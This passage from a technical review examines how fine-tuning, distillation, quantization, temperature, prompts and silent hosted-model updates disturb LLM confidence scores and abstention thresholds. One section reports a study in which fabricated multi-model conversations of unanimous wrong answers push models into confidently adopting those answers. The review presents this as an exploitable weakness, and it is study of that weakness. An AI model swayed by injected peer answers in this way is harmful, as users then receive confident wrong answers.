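All three kinds of training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same mixture of mathematics problems. The supervised version learned only from a 32-billion-parameter teacher's solutions that reached the right answer. The reinforcement-learning version used GRPO with a reward for right final answers. The distilled version wrote its own solutions and learned from the same teacher's probabilities at each token (a word or word fragment).

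The researchers measured the model's confidence at each point by averaging −log p over the 20 most likely next tokens. This score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because −log p is then large for the other 19. They first computed the score before the model had written anything, and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the model's most common answer over many attempts was right.

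They then had the model write 256 solutions per problem and averaged the score over each solution. To test whether this average identified good solutions, they compared a majority vote among all the solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%.

| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four benchmarks | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
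| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it failed than on problems it solved. AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks. It was lowest on AMC 2023, at 0.180, and was 0.255 on MATH500, the largest of the four. A system with a threshold on this score would tend to attempt the problems the model fails and abstain on the ones it can solve. Confidence over finished solutions, however, was most useful in this same model. Filtering by it raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but lowered accuracy by at least 5 points for the supervised and distilled versions.

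The AUROC compares one problem with another, as an abstention threshold must. The voting test compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't show that confidence over finished solutions would make a good abstention score. The evidence is also limited to four mathematics benchmarks, two of which have only 30 problems each.

Li and colleagues traced the pattern to how confidence changes over the course of a solution. In the reinforcement-learning version, right and wrong solutions had similar confidence at the start and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled version, right solutions started with higher confidence, but wrong ones had overtaken them by the end. The supervised version kept a fairly steady gap throughout, which made its confidence the most useful for stopping bad solutions early. On one competition benchmark, doing so cut the text written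 to 30% of the full amount and raised average accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

The two studies seem to disagree about supervised fine-tuning. It raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 for Xie and colleagues and lowered it from 0.594 to 0.526 for Li and colleagues. The studies use different scores, but the training data probably matter too. Xie and colleagues trained the model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, whereas Li and colleagues trained only on right solutions, which teach a model how to solve problems but not which problems it will fail. The logarithmic penalty makes a model match the frequencies in its training data, so the model can't learn its failure rate from data that contain no failures.

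### Learning certainty from a teacher

In the study by Li and colleagues, the teacher was a larger model, but in another form of distillation a model teaches itself. One copy is given extra material, such as an expert's demonstration or a correct solution, and a second copy, the student, learns to match its output from the question alone. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the confidence a model states in words, such as "Confidence: 0.85". The first copy is nearly certain because it has the solution, and the student learns to express the same certainty without having seen it.

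One study tested two methods of self-distillation on two open models, using a science task and a tool-use task. Average stated confidence rose in all eight combinations, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank in every case, though only slightly in some. The paper nonetheless says that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

Ranking declined more in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer received a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, distillation cut this from 0.396 to 0.085. After distillation, stated confidence averaged 0.996, so most pairs were probably tied at or near 1. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. In the other three comparisons of the same method, the measure rose twice and fell once.

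Their repair changes only what the model learns to state as its confidence:

1. The model attempts each training question several times without the extra material. Eight attempts were enough.
2. A checker grades the attempts, and the share that succeed becomes the confidence target.
3. The training procedure writes this number over the stated confidence, both in the student's answer and in the material the teacher sees.
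4. Distillation then proceeds as before.

For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the ranking measure recovered to 0.555 and accuracy rose slightly, from 67.6% to 70.6%. Average stated confidence fell to 0.699, almost equal to accuracy. However, calibration error was still 0.228, so confidence was right on average but often too high or too low for particular groups of answers. The repair also worked when the model was trained on tool use and then on chemistry. Calibration error on chemistry was 0.126 with the repair and 0.513 with ordinary distillation.

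### When a new threshold is not enough

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives an example of what recalibration cannot do. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is always right on one family of questions, which makes up 80% of the total, and always wrong on the other. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated, but both families still get the same score. The mean squared error of the confidence falls only from 0.17 to 0.16, and the remaining 0.16 comes entirely from the difference in accuracy between the families. A system that uses this score to decide when to abstain can either answer everything, with 20% errors, or answer nothing.

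On the trivia questions, the DPO version of Qwen3-4B had a higher AUROC than the starting model (0.851 versus 0.829), so a check of average ranking would have passed it. But its accuracy was nearly flat across the four most confident tenths of its answers, between 87% and 90%. Whether the system accepts the top one, two, three or four tenths, at least 10.8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If an operator allows an error rate of at most 10%, the starting model could answer about 27% of the questions, the reinforcement-learning version about 38%, and the DPO version, as far as these figures show, none. These rates include no margin for sampling error, which a Clopper–Pearson limit would add.

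AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict threshold depends only on the most confident part of the ranking. Rounding can erase the differences between scores in that part. When the starting model's answers are sorted by confidence and split into tenths, the top six tenths all have an average score of 1.000 to three decimals, but accuracy rises from 45% in the lowest of the six to 94% in the highest. The later digits therefore still help separate right answers from wrong ones, and a system that stores rounded scores loses that information.

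When a model's confidence score no longer reliably ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the operator can let the model answer fewer questions, change the score, or have the model retrained. The simplest change is to reverse the score if it tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones. For the reinforcement-learning version in the study by Li and colleagues, this would turn an average AUROC of 0.320 into 0.680, slightly better than the distilled version's 0.644. The operator needs graded answers to detect a backwards ranking, and another update could change its direction again.

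Li and colleagues instead tried averaging confidence over only part of each solution. For the reinforcement-learning version, they used the last 40%, which raised the best voting accuracy from 62.8% to 63.5%. For the distilled version, they used the first 60%, which helped a little, but accuracy remained below that of an ordinary majority vote. Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores trained explicitly to separate easy cases from hard ones.

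Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, but its effect on accuracy depends on the examples used. When they fine-tuned on the published solutions to the school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, apparently because the style of reasoning differed from the model's own. With correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

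Developers can also include calibration in the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. The model earns 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for misjudged confidence. If the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0, a model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.30 on average by stating 1.0 and 0.21 by stating 0.7.

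Training a model for calibration as well as accuracy can make it less accurate. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% on science questions with ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.8% with RLCR, while calibration error improved only from 0.169 to 0.143. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute the trade-off to a conflict between the two goals' gradients, the directions in which training for each goal changes the model's weights. They separate the goals during training and report accuracy similar to that of ordinary GRPO. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives conditions under which a single reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

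All of these training repairs change the model's confidence scores again, so the operator has to set the threshold afterward. They also require access to the weights. A customer who can use a model only through a provider's interface usually has to find a better confidence score or let the system answer fewer questions.

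## How much reliability is lost when the old threshold is kept after fine-tuning?

Most of what is known about this loss comes from *Continual Calibration*, published in April 2026 by Shihab and colleagues, who fine-tuned five open models on one task after another and kept using thresholds set before the changes. On classification tasks, coverage fell by 20.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Almost nobody else has measured this loss directly on language models.

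### The experiment

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3 1B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B with low-rank adapters, the most common way to fine-tune a model with limited computing resources. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which in this study had 16 columns and 16 rows respectively. In Llama-3 8B, a query matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million, while its adapter has about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

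Each model went through eight training sequences. Two rotated through the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. Three started with general reading questions and moved on to law, medicine or programming. One covered exam questions in five bands of difficulty, one covered five news topics, and the last combined the law, difficulty and news sequences as a stress test. The target coverage was 90% throughout, and the averages are over three random seeds for each model and sequence.

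The most striking result was for Llama-3 8B, whose coverage on GLUE fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy changed by at most three points. Doula and Mühlhäuser found a drop in coverage from 0.902 to 0.639 on a harder exam benchmark when they changed only the serving settings.

Random variation can't explain drops this large. Results usually differed by 1 to 3 points between seeds. Task order mattered somewhat more. When Shihab and colleagues ran the GLUE tasks in five random orders on Pythia-1.4B, the coverage loss had a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

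### One task from start to finish

The sentence-comparison task mentioned earlier, on which coverage went from 0.87 to 0.34 and then to 1.00, was MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks. It gives the model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The model was Pythia-1.4B, and the first fine-tune was on an unrelated task. (The starting value of 0.87 is close enough to the target, since a threshold set on 200 questions typically misses by about two points.)

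Pythia-1.4B initially answered only 30% of MNLI questions correctly, no better than guessing among three labels, which may explain the fall. Suppose the model typically gives the three labels probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the prediction set includes any label that meets a threshold of 0.20. The set then contains nearly every label, so it nearly always contains the true one. If fine-tuning sharpens the probabilities to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the same threshold admits only the top label. The set then contains the true label only when the model's first choice is right, which is about a third of the time for a model that is guessing.

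The rise in coverage to 1.00 is also a problem, although it looks like perfect reliability if nobody checks the size of the sets. A model this weak is very unlikely to be right on every question, so many of its sets must have held more than one label. A system that answers only when the set has one label would abstain on all of those questions. If so, the same threshold would at first have let through nearly every guess, about two thirds of them wrong, and later withheld many or all of the answers.

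### Is accuracy a fair comparison?

Shihab and colleagues report as their main finding that reliability, measured by coverage, can collapse while accuracy hardly changes. The MNLI example is weak evidence for this because the model starts at chance and has almost no accuracy to lose, so its steady accuracy doesn't show whether the update was harmless. This problem doesn't affect every result, since even the weakest model, Pythia-410M, lost about 8 points of accuracy on average across the classification sequences. The contrast between coverage and accuracy is more convincing for Llama-3 8B, which lost about 4 points.

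More accurate models should also lose less coverage. On a task with two options and a 90% coverage target, a model that is right on 60% of questions needs both options in many of its sets. Sharpening can shrink all of these sets to one option, which lowers coverage by 30 points even though the model's preferred answers haven't changed. If the model is right on 88% of questions, sharpening can lower coverage by only about 2 points, because the top option stays in the set. If it is right on 95%, sharpening can even raise coverage, because the model meets the 90% target by leaving some sets empty, and sharpening fills them. The average loss of 20.6 points across small open models is therefore a poor forecast for a strong model on questions that are easy for it.

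Some of the lost coverage may also be needless abstention rather than wrong answers. When a prediction set has one member, that member is the model's first choice, so a system that answers only in such cases can't give more wrong answers than the model would if it answered everything. At a coverage of 0.61, 39% of the sets miss the correct answer. If the model's first choice is right on 75% of the questions, at most 25 of those 39 percentage points can be wrong answers. The other 14 or more must come from empty sets, where the system abstains even though the model's first choice was right. So if Llama-3 8B was right on more than 61% of the GLUE questions, part of its coverage loss was needless abstention. Comparing coverage with accuracy on the same questions would show which problem an operator has.

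The study attributes the losses to the distance between the old and new score distributions, which accounts for 89% of the variation in coverage drift. This explanation is partly true by definition. If all updates moved the scores in the same pattern and differed only in how far, the figure would be close to 100% whatever caused the movement. The 89% figure therefore doesn't show which features of an update move the scores.

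For the programming sequence, Shihab and colleagues used a substitute measure, because a programming problem has no fixed list of possible answers. The model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the system kept those whose average probability per token was high enough. A problem counted as covered if at least one of the kept programs passed its tests. Llama-3 8B lost 25 points on this measure. A fresh threshold recovered all but 2 points, which suggests that the old threshold, rather than worse programs, caused most of the loss. But a problem can count as covered when the system keeps perhaps two dozen programs and only one works, which does not give a user an answer to rely on. Shihab and colleagues call this part exploratory and say that their guarantee does not extend to it.

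The paper's sample sizes are also hard to reconcile with its datasets. It reports 10,000 training questions, 1,000 calibration questions and 2,000 test questions for every task, but several of the datasets are far smaller: COPA, a reasoning task in SuperGLUE, has 1,000 questions in total, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Either the samples for these tasks were smaller than reported, or they reused questions. If calibration or test questions also appeared in training, the coverage figures for those tasks would be unreliable. Shihab and colleagues promise to release their data splits and logs once the paper is accepted, which would show which questions were used.

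### Methods that prevent forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, and researchers have developed many methods to prevent this. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them on Llama-3 8B with the mixed stress-test sequence, again keeping the old thresholds.

| Method | How it protects earlier tasks | Accuracy lost (points) | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.3 | 33.1 |
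| Synaptic intelligence | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Same idea, with a different measure of importance | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps outputs on the new data close to the old model's | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| PackNet | Reserves separate weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| Experience replay, 1% | Mixes a few old examples into training | 3.2 | 25.3 |
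| A-GEM | Adjusts updates that would hurt results on stored examples | 2.9 | 24.6 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each new adapter from overlapping with earlier ones | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| DualPrompt | Freezes the model and learns added prompt vectors | 2.1 | 23.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | Same idea, with prompts assembled from shared parts | 2.0 | 22.9 |
| Experience replay, 5% | Mixes in more old examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |

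Replaying 5% of old examples, the best method for accuracy, removed about four fifths of the accuracy loss but less than a third of the coverage loss. The methods that protected accuracy best mostly protected coverage best too, but extrapolating this trend to a method with no accuracy loss still gives a coverage loss of roughly 20 points. This would be expected if the methods mainly preserve which answer the model prefers, rather than its probabilities on the old task, which the threshold depends on.

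PackNet's 30-point loss is puzzling because the method is designed to lock the weights that an earlier task uses, so the model's output on that task should not change as long as the system knows which task it is facing. The loss suggests that the threshold was set before PackNet trimmed the task's weights, or that the system used the wrong set of weights at test time. If so, the figure reflects Shihab and colleagues' test setup more than a weakness of the method.

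The same comparison lists an accuracy loss of only 1.9 points for the paper's own repair, which resets the threshold after every update. But changing a threshold can't change the model's answers, and another table in the paper gives a loss of about 8 points for the same model and sequence. The lower figure is probably an error or the result of combining the repair with another method. It doesn't affect the coverage losses of the ten methods, but it is a reason to treat small differences in this comparison with caution.

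### Other evidence from fine-tuned models

The experiment by Xie and colleagues on trivia questions, described above, comes closest to a direct test of an old threshold. It involved one model and one fine-tune. The estimated error rate among direct answers rose with a threshold of 0.10 and fell with one of 0.90.

That fine-tune greatly improved calibration, whereas the ones in *Continual Calibration* badly damaged it, and the old threshold doesn't carry over in either case. The choice of training data may account for much of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning rewards calibrated probabilities, but only on the kinds of question in the training set, so training on a new task does nothing to keep probabilities calibrated on earlier ones. Xie and colleagues tested their model on the tasks it had trained on, while Shihab and colleagues also tested theirs on earlier tasks.

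*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention error itself after a series of fine-tunes. Its models, built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, choose from a list of options. They first trained on four classification and question-answering tasks, then on batches of banking requests, more of the original data, financial tweets and general customer requests. The system kept an update only if the update clearly improved accuracy on held-out questions. It also set new thresholds along the way, so the main results don't show how the old threshold would have performed.

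With a 10% risk budget, the smaller model answered 64.5% of questions from the original tasks and got 11.6% of those wrong. The larger model answered 85.7% and got 4.7% of those wrong. The smaller model's error rate is above the budget, but it comes from one training run and about 258 answers, so sampling error alone could explain the excess. The budget was not a demanding test for the larger model, which would have been wrong on only 10.7% of these questions if it had answered all of them.

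Saeed and colleagues also tested thresholds that were not specific to each new task. On the original tasks, these kept the error rate between 5.0% and 9.6%, within the budget, across both models and three ways of training. The paper does not state whether these thresholds were set before the updates. If they were, this is the best available evidence that an old threshold can keep errors within budget through several fine-tunes. The same thresholds did badly on the new tasks. The larger model was right on 96% of the general customer requests, but the system abstained on all of them.

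Their paper describes its results as in line with the finding of Shihab and colleagues, but those results don't replicate the 20-point loss under an old threshold. They show a reset threshold just missing its target on 258 answers.

### Confidence can move while accuracy stays put

The evidence for the basic mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the size of the loss. Saeed and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after its first fine-tune on nine test sets that differed from its training data. Average accuracy barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.1%, but calibration error fell from 0.182 to 0.126. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen no reason to change the threshold.

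Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a change in the other direction when comparing successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy changed by only half a point. Overconfidence rose in all four models, but their preference data come from only two sources, so they are not four independent cases.

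Most of this was a change of scale. Once Moon had fitted a temperature to each version, calibration error differed by at most 0.015 between the two stages, and ranking quality by at most 0.016. A new threshold should therefore recover nearly all of the old performance on such questions. Moon did not apply an old threshold to the later models, so his results show the cause of the problem but not how much reliability is lost.

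### A result close to zero

An update can also leave coverage nearly unchanged. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) trained 480 small, simple statistical models on synthetic data to imitate averaged predictions from several sites. When the threshold from one model was used for the others, mean coverage stayed within 3 points of the 90% target. However, these were not language models, and because they all learned the same task, switching between them is a much smaller change than moving from one task to another.

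Dubey and Huo give a theoretical reason for the small loss. If two models both predict the true distribution of answers well, their scores must be similar, so a threshold should carry over from one to the other. Suppose K is a model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a standard measure of prediction error, and f limits how tightly the scores of a perfect model can bunch together. Each model then adds at most

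f × (K + √(2K))

to the possible loss of coverage. The square root makes this a weak promise. With f = 1 and a very small divergence of 0.01 for both models, each contributes up to 15 points, so the bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to about 60%. The measured losses were far smaller. The bound also requires both models to be good at the task in question, and a model fine-tuned on something else may no longer be.

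### How far the evidence reaches

*Continual Calibration* is almost the only study that measures how stale thresholds perform in fine-tuned language models. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and no comparable test exists for the much larger models behind today's commercial systems. Within the study, larger models did not clearly lose less, since Llama-3 8B lost 31 points on GLUE and 33 on the mixed sequence. But the models tested were also much less accurate than current commercial ones, and higher accuracy limits how much coverage a model can lose through sharpening.

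The study also measured prediction sets, not the error rate among answered questions. Where researchers have measured that error rate under an old threshold, they have usually changed something other than the weights. Salem and colleagues, for example, kept the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B and changed only the wording of the prompt. The error rate was 7.7% with the original prompt, 4.3% with one new wording and 9.9% with another. Fine-tuning could plausibly have effects in both directions too, as it did for Xie and colleagues, but nobody has yet run that test across many models and tasks.

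## Do changes in serving settings, prompts or hosted versions have the same effect?

An operator can cause an abstention threshold to stop working without retraining the model. The threshold is a cutoff on scores, which also depend on the temperature, the precision with which the serving software stores the weights, and the wording of the prompt. A customer of a hosted model controls only some of these and may not be told when the others change.

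### How temperature and precision change a score

Lowering the temperature sharpens a model's probabilities, which can push the true answer out of the prediction set, as in the earlier MNLI example. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 raises the ratio of any two options' probabilities to the fourth power, so a wrong answer that was twice as probable as the true one becomes 16 times as probable.

An operator who runs the model directly can avoid this by computing confidence at a fixed temperature, whatever temperature the software uses to generate the answer. That doesn't help if the confidence score is based on agreement among samples, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied.

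Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16, so the weights have to be rounded. Operators accept this because it saves memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4 at 4 bits. Rounding changes most weights slightly, and the errors pass through every layer into the raw scores. Unlike a change of temperature, rounding affects each question differently, so it can change which answer scores highest and how questions rank by confidence.

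### Twelve ways to serve the same model

Doula and Mühlhäuser published the most thorough test of these two settings in October 2026. They served eight open models of up to about 7 billion parameters in twelve configurations each, combining three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and a 4-bit format called nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). The four benchmarks were MobileActions, where the model picks an action for a phone to carry out; DBpedia-14, where it sorts texts into 14 categories; CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question; and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each.

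A threshold with a coverage target of 90% was set for each of twelve configurations. All twelve thresholds were then applied to models served at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, the configuration for which only one of them had been set.

| Benchmark | Options kept, matched threshold | Coverage, matched | Coverage, average of the other eleven | Coverage, worst of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
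| MobileActions | 1.0 | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |
| DBpedia-14 | 1.6 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |

All figures are averages over the eight models.

Doula and Mühlhäuser stress how uneven the damage is, but they offer no theory that predicts it. Much of the variation tracks the number of options in the matched sets, with coverage falling more on benchmarks that required more options. The same pattern appears within MobileActions, where the three models with the largest matched sets lost 2 to 3 points of coverage on average, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had the smallest, gained almost 4. Qwen2.5-7B also over-covered on DBpedia-14, at 0.946 against a matched coverage of 0.908. This fits the earlier argument that sharpening hurts accurate models least and can raise their coverage by filling empty sets.

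Accurate models are vulnerable to the opposite change. Doula and Mühlhäuser also served the 4-bit models at all four temperatures and used the worst threshold in each case. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, coverage then averaged only 0.220. The sets contained only 0.222 options on average, so at least 78% of them were empty, and nearly every option in the rest was right. A system that answers only when the set has one member would have abstained on most questions and made almost no mistakes. A likely cause is that the threshold was set at a low temperature and requires a level of confidence that the model rarely reaches at a high one.

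On MMLU-Pro, the risk is wrong answers. With the worst threshold, the sets shrank from 7.1 options to 2.6 on average, and about half of them missed the true answer. Many more sets probably contained only one option, which an abstaining system would have given as its answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not count how many of these answers were wrong.

They conclude that changing temperature or precision alone is enough to cause damage, but their experiments don't quite establish this. In one, they held the serving temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three precisions; in the other, they held the precision at 4 bits and averaged over the four temperatures. In both, most of the mismatched thresholds came from configurations that differed in temperature as well as precision. The results suggest that temperature caused most of the damage. Averaging over precisions hardly changed the mean coverage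 on MMLU-Pro (0.648 instead of 0.639), whereas averaging over temperatures raised it to 0.842. Six of the eleven mismatched thresholds came from temperatures of 1.5 or 2, which are probably higher than most operators would choose for factual questions, so the average loss may overstate what a typical operator would see.

### Hedging against an unknown configuration

An operator who knows which configuration is running can keep a separate threshold for each configuration and apply the matching one. Doula and Mühlhäuser examined two hedges for operators who don't know which configuration is running.

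The simpler hedge is to calculate a threshold for every configuration on the operator's list and always use the largest. A larger threshold can only add options to a set, so coverage is at least 90% in every listed configuration. This guarantee doesn't cover configurations that the operator left out.

The other hedge tries to work out which configuration produced the scores:

1. Use half of the calibration data to set a threshold for each configuration, this time with a 95% target.
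2. For a new question, count how many options each of the twelve thresholds would keep.
3. Feed the twelve counts to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each configuration is.
4. Use the other half of the calibration data to turn these estimates into a list of plausible configurations that contains the real one at least 95% of the time.
5. Apply the largest threshold on that list.

The two 5% allowances add up to the original 10%. The guessing method usually produces larger sets than the largest threshold does, because the stricter target in its first step adds more options than the guess removes. With models served at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, the matched threshold kept 7.1 options per MMLU-Pro question, the largest threshold 7.5 and the guessing method 8.6. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the guessing method reached 100% coverage by keeping nearly every option.

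The largest threshold seems to add few options here only because a temperature of 0.5 already requires a large threshold. Across all four temperatures, the two hedges kept an average of 8.9 and 9.2 of the roughly 9.5 available options, so a system that answers only when one option remains would have answered almost no questions.

Pooling the calibration data from all twelve configurations takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. At 4 bits, the pooled threshold covered an average of 89.7% of MMLU-Pro answers across the four temperatures, almost exactly the target, but it covered only 68.6% at a temperature of 0.5. The guarantee applies to the mixture of configurations, so over-coverage in some can offset a large shortfall in another.

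The equivalent of the first hedge for an abstention threshold is to use the strictest threshold found in any configuration. This works if the operator limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, because a stricter threshold can never add a wrong answer. It may not work for selective risk, which can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. To limit selective risk, the operator would have to test the same threshold in every configuration and use it only if it passes in all of them.

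### A new prompt with an old threshold

Salem and colleagues measured selective risk directly on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their July 2026 study is mostly about separate thresholds for groups of questions, but its tests of prompts and precision use a single threshold. The confidence score is the probability of the chosen option, and the main benchmark is ARC Challenge, which has 1,172 school science questions with four options each. They split the questions in half at random, tested 100 candidate thresholds on one half, chose the most permissive one that passed a Clopper–Pearson test, and measured errors on the other half. They repeated this 500 times, with a risk budget of 10% and a failure allowance of 5%.

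Even with nothing changed, the error rate exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of the splits, about twice the failure allowance. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. It seems more likely that the excess arose because they tested up to 100 thresholds at the full failure allowance, without the correction described earlier, and because the test half is small enough for its measured error rate to exceed 10% by chance. Small overshoots in this study are therefore weak evidence that a change made the threshold fail.

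One prompt change had a sizable effect on Qwen3-4B. Salem and colleagues set an abstention threshold with a default prompt and kept it when they switched to a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps. The counts below scale their averages to 1,000 questions.

| Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 869 | 63 | 7.3% |
| Reasoning prompt, old threshold | 674 | 137 | 20.3% |
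| Reasoning prompt, new threshold | 360 | 24 | 6.7% |

Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning prompt made the model spread its probability more widely, which left the old threshold too permissive. This can't fully explain the result, because if the prompt had only lowered every confidence score, the error rate should have fallen along with the number of questions answered, as in the earlier example of halved log-odds. The system did answer fewer questions, but its error rate didn't fall.

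The counts suggest a different cause. With the default prompt and no abstention, Qwen3-4B got about 126 of 1,000 questions wrong. With the reasoning prompt, it got 137 wrong out of just the 674 it answered, so the new prompt must have introduced new errors, many of them made with high confidence. One possible reason is that the system read the option probabilities when the model was about to write out its reasoning rather than choose an option. An operator who watched only participation would have seen it fall from 87% to 67% and might have concluded that the system had become more cautious.

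Recalibration brought the error rate back within budget, but the model then answered little more than a third of the questions. This drop was hard to avoid, because about 36% of the 314 answers that the new threshold removed were wrong. An operator in this position would do better to go back to the old prompt.

A third prompt, in formal academic wording, made hardly any difference. Qwen3-4B answered 90.0% of the questions with a selective risk of 7.8%, and a new threshold gave the same result. Llama-3.1-8B stayed within the budget under every prompt. The size of a wording change does not reliably predict the damage, so an operator has to check each new prompt on graded questions. Salem and colleagues estimate that this takes a few hundred questions.

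### Lower precision with a new threshold

In their precision test, Salem and colleagues recalibrated at every precision and never reused a threshold from another. The test therefore shows how quantization affects results when the operator recalibrates each time. Average selective risk stayed at or below 7.0% for every model at every precision, but participation fell.

| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit to 4-bit | Answered at 16 bits | Answered at 8 bits | Answered at 4 bits |
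|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% to 84.6% | 84.9% | 81.3% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% to 79.3% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% to 74.1% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 5.8% |

All three models lost about 3 or 4 points of accuracy, but Gemma's participation fell by four fifths. By Kotte's formula, if Gemma's confidence score were perfect, the drop in accuracy would raise the share of questions it must decline from 13.7% to 17.7%, which explains only a small part of the fall in participation. Gemma's confidence was already a poor guide at 16 bits, where the system declined 70.6% of the questions. Rounding seems to have made it worse among the most confident answers, which matter most for a strict threshold.

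The 5.8% is also an average over 500 splits, probably including many in which no threshold passed and the system answered nothing. At 4 bits, Gemma's error rate exceeded the budget in 15% of splits, even though its average was 2.5%. Balaji's simulations showed that thresholds that pass in such a marginal case are more likely to have passed by luck.

Salem and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold after every change of precision. Neither their study nor the averages from Doula and Mühlhäuser show how much harm an operator would do by keeping the old threshold when only the precision changes.

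### Other models' answers in the prompt

A prompt can also contain text that the operator didn't write. In systems where several models discuss a question, each model's prompt includes the others' answers. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set thresholds on four open models answering alone, then gave the models the same kind of questions with an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer.

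With one threshold shared by all four models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage was still only 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did no better. When the conversation turned one of its right answers into a wrong one, the prediction set contained only that wrong answer 71% of the time, so a system that acts on single-member sets would have acted on it.

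Calibrating on questions that came with such conversations restored 90% coverage for a predictor that combined the four models. But this predictor then gave a set containing a single answer for 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone. The fix also requires the operator to know in advance what kind of conversation the models will receive, which an attacker can change.

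### Hosted models

Customers who use a model through a provider's interface face all of these changes, plus updates to the model itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose. All nine providers offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed version. Only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to.

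General model names are meant to point to different versions over time. In the documentation that Abraham and Bucknall quote, Anthropic tells customers that its convenience names "update over time", and Google says that its auto-updated Gemini name always points to the latest stable model. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer who set a threshold for that name in the first month and never changed it would have applied it to a series of different models.

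Pinning a version removes this source of change, but providers can still alter system prompts, safety filters or precision. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model behind a name is the one the provider evaluated. Among the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model. It serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. Another host, Replicate, labels every deployment with a hash computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using the same deployment.

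Outsiders can detect some of these changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because they depend slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, so they compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps.

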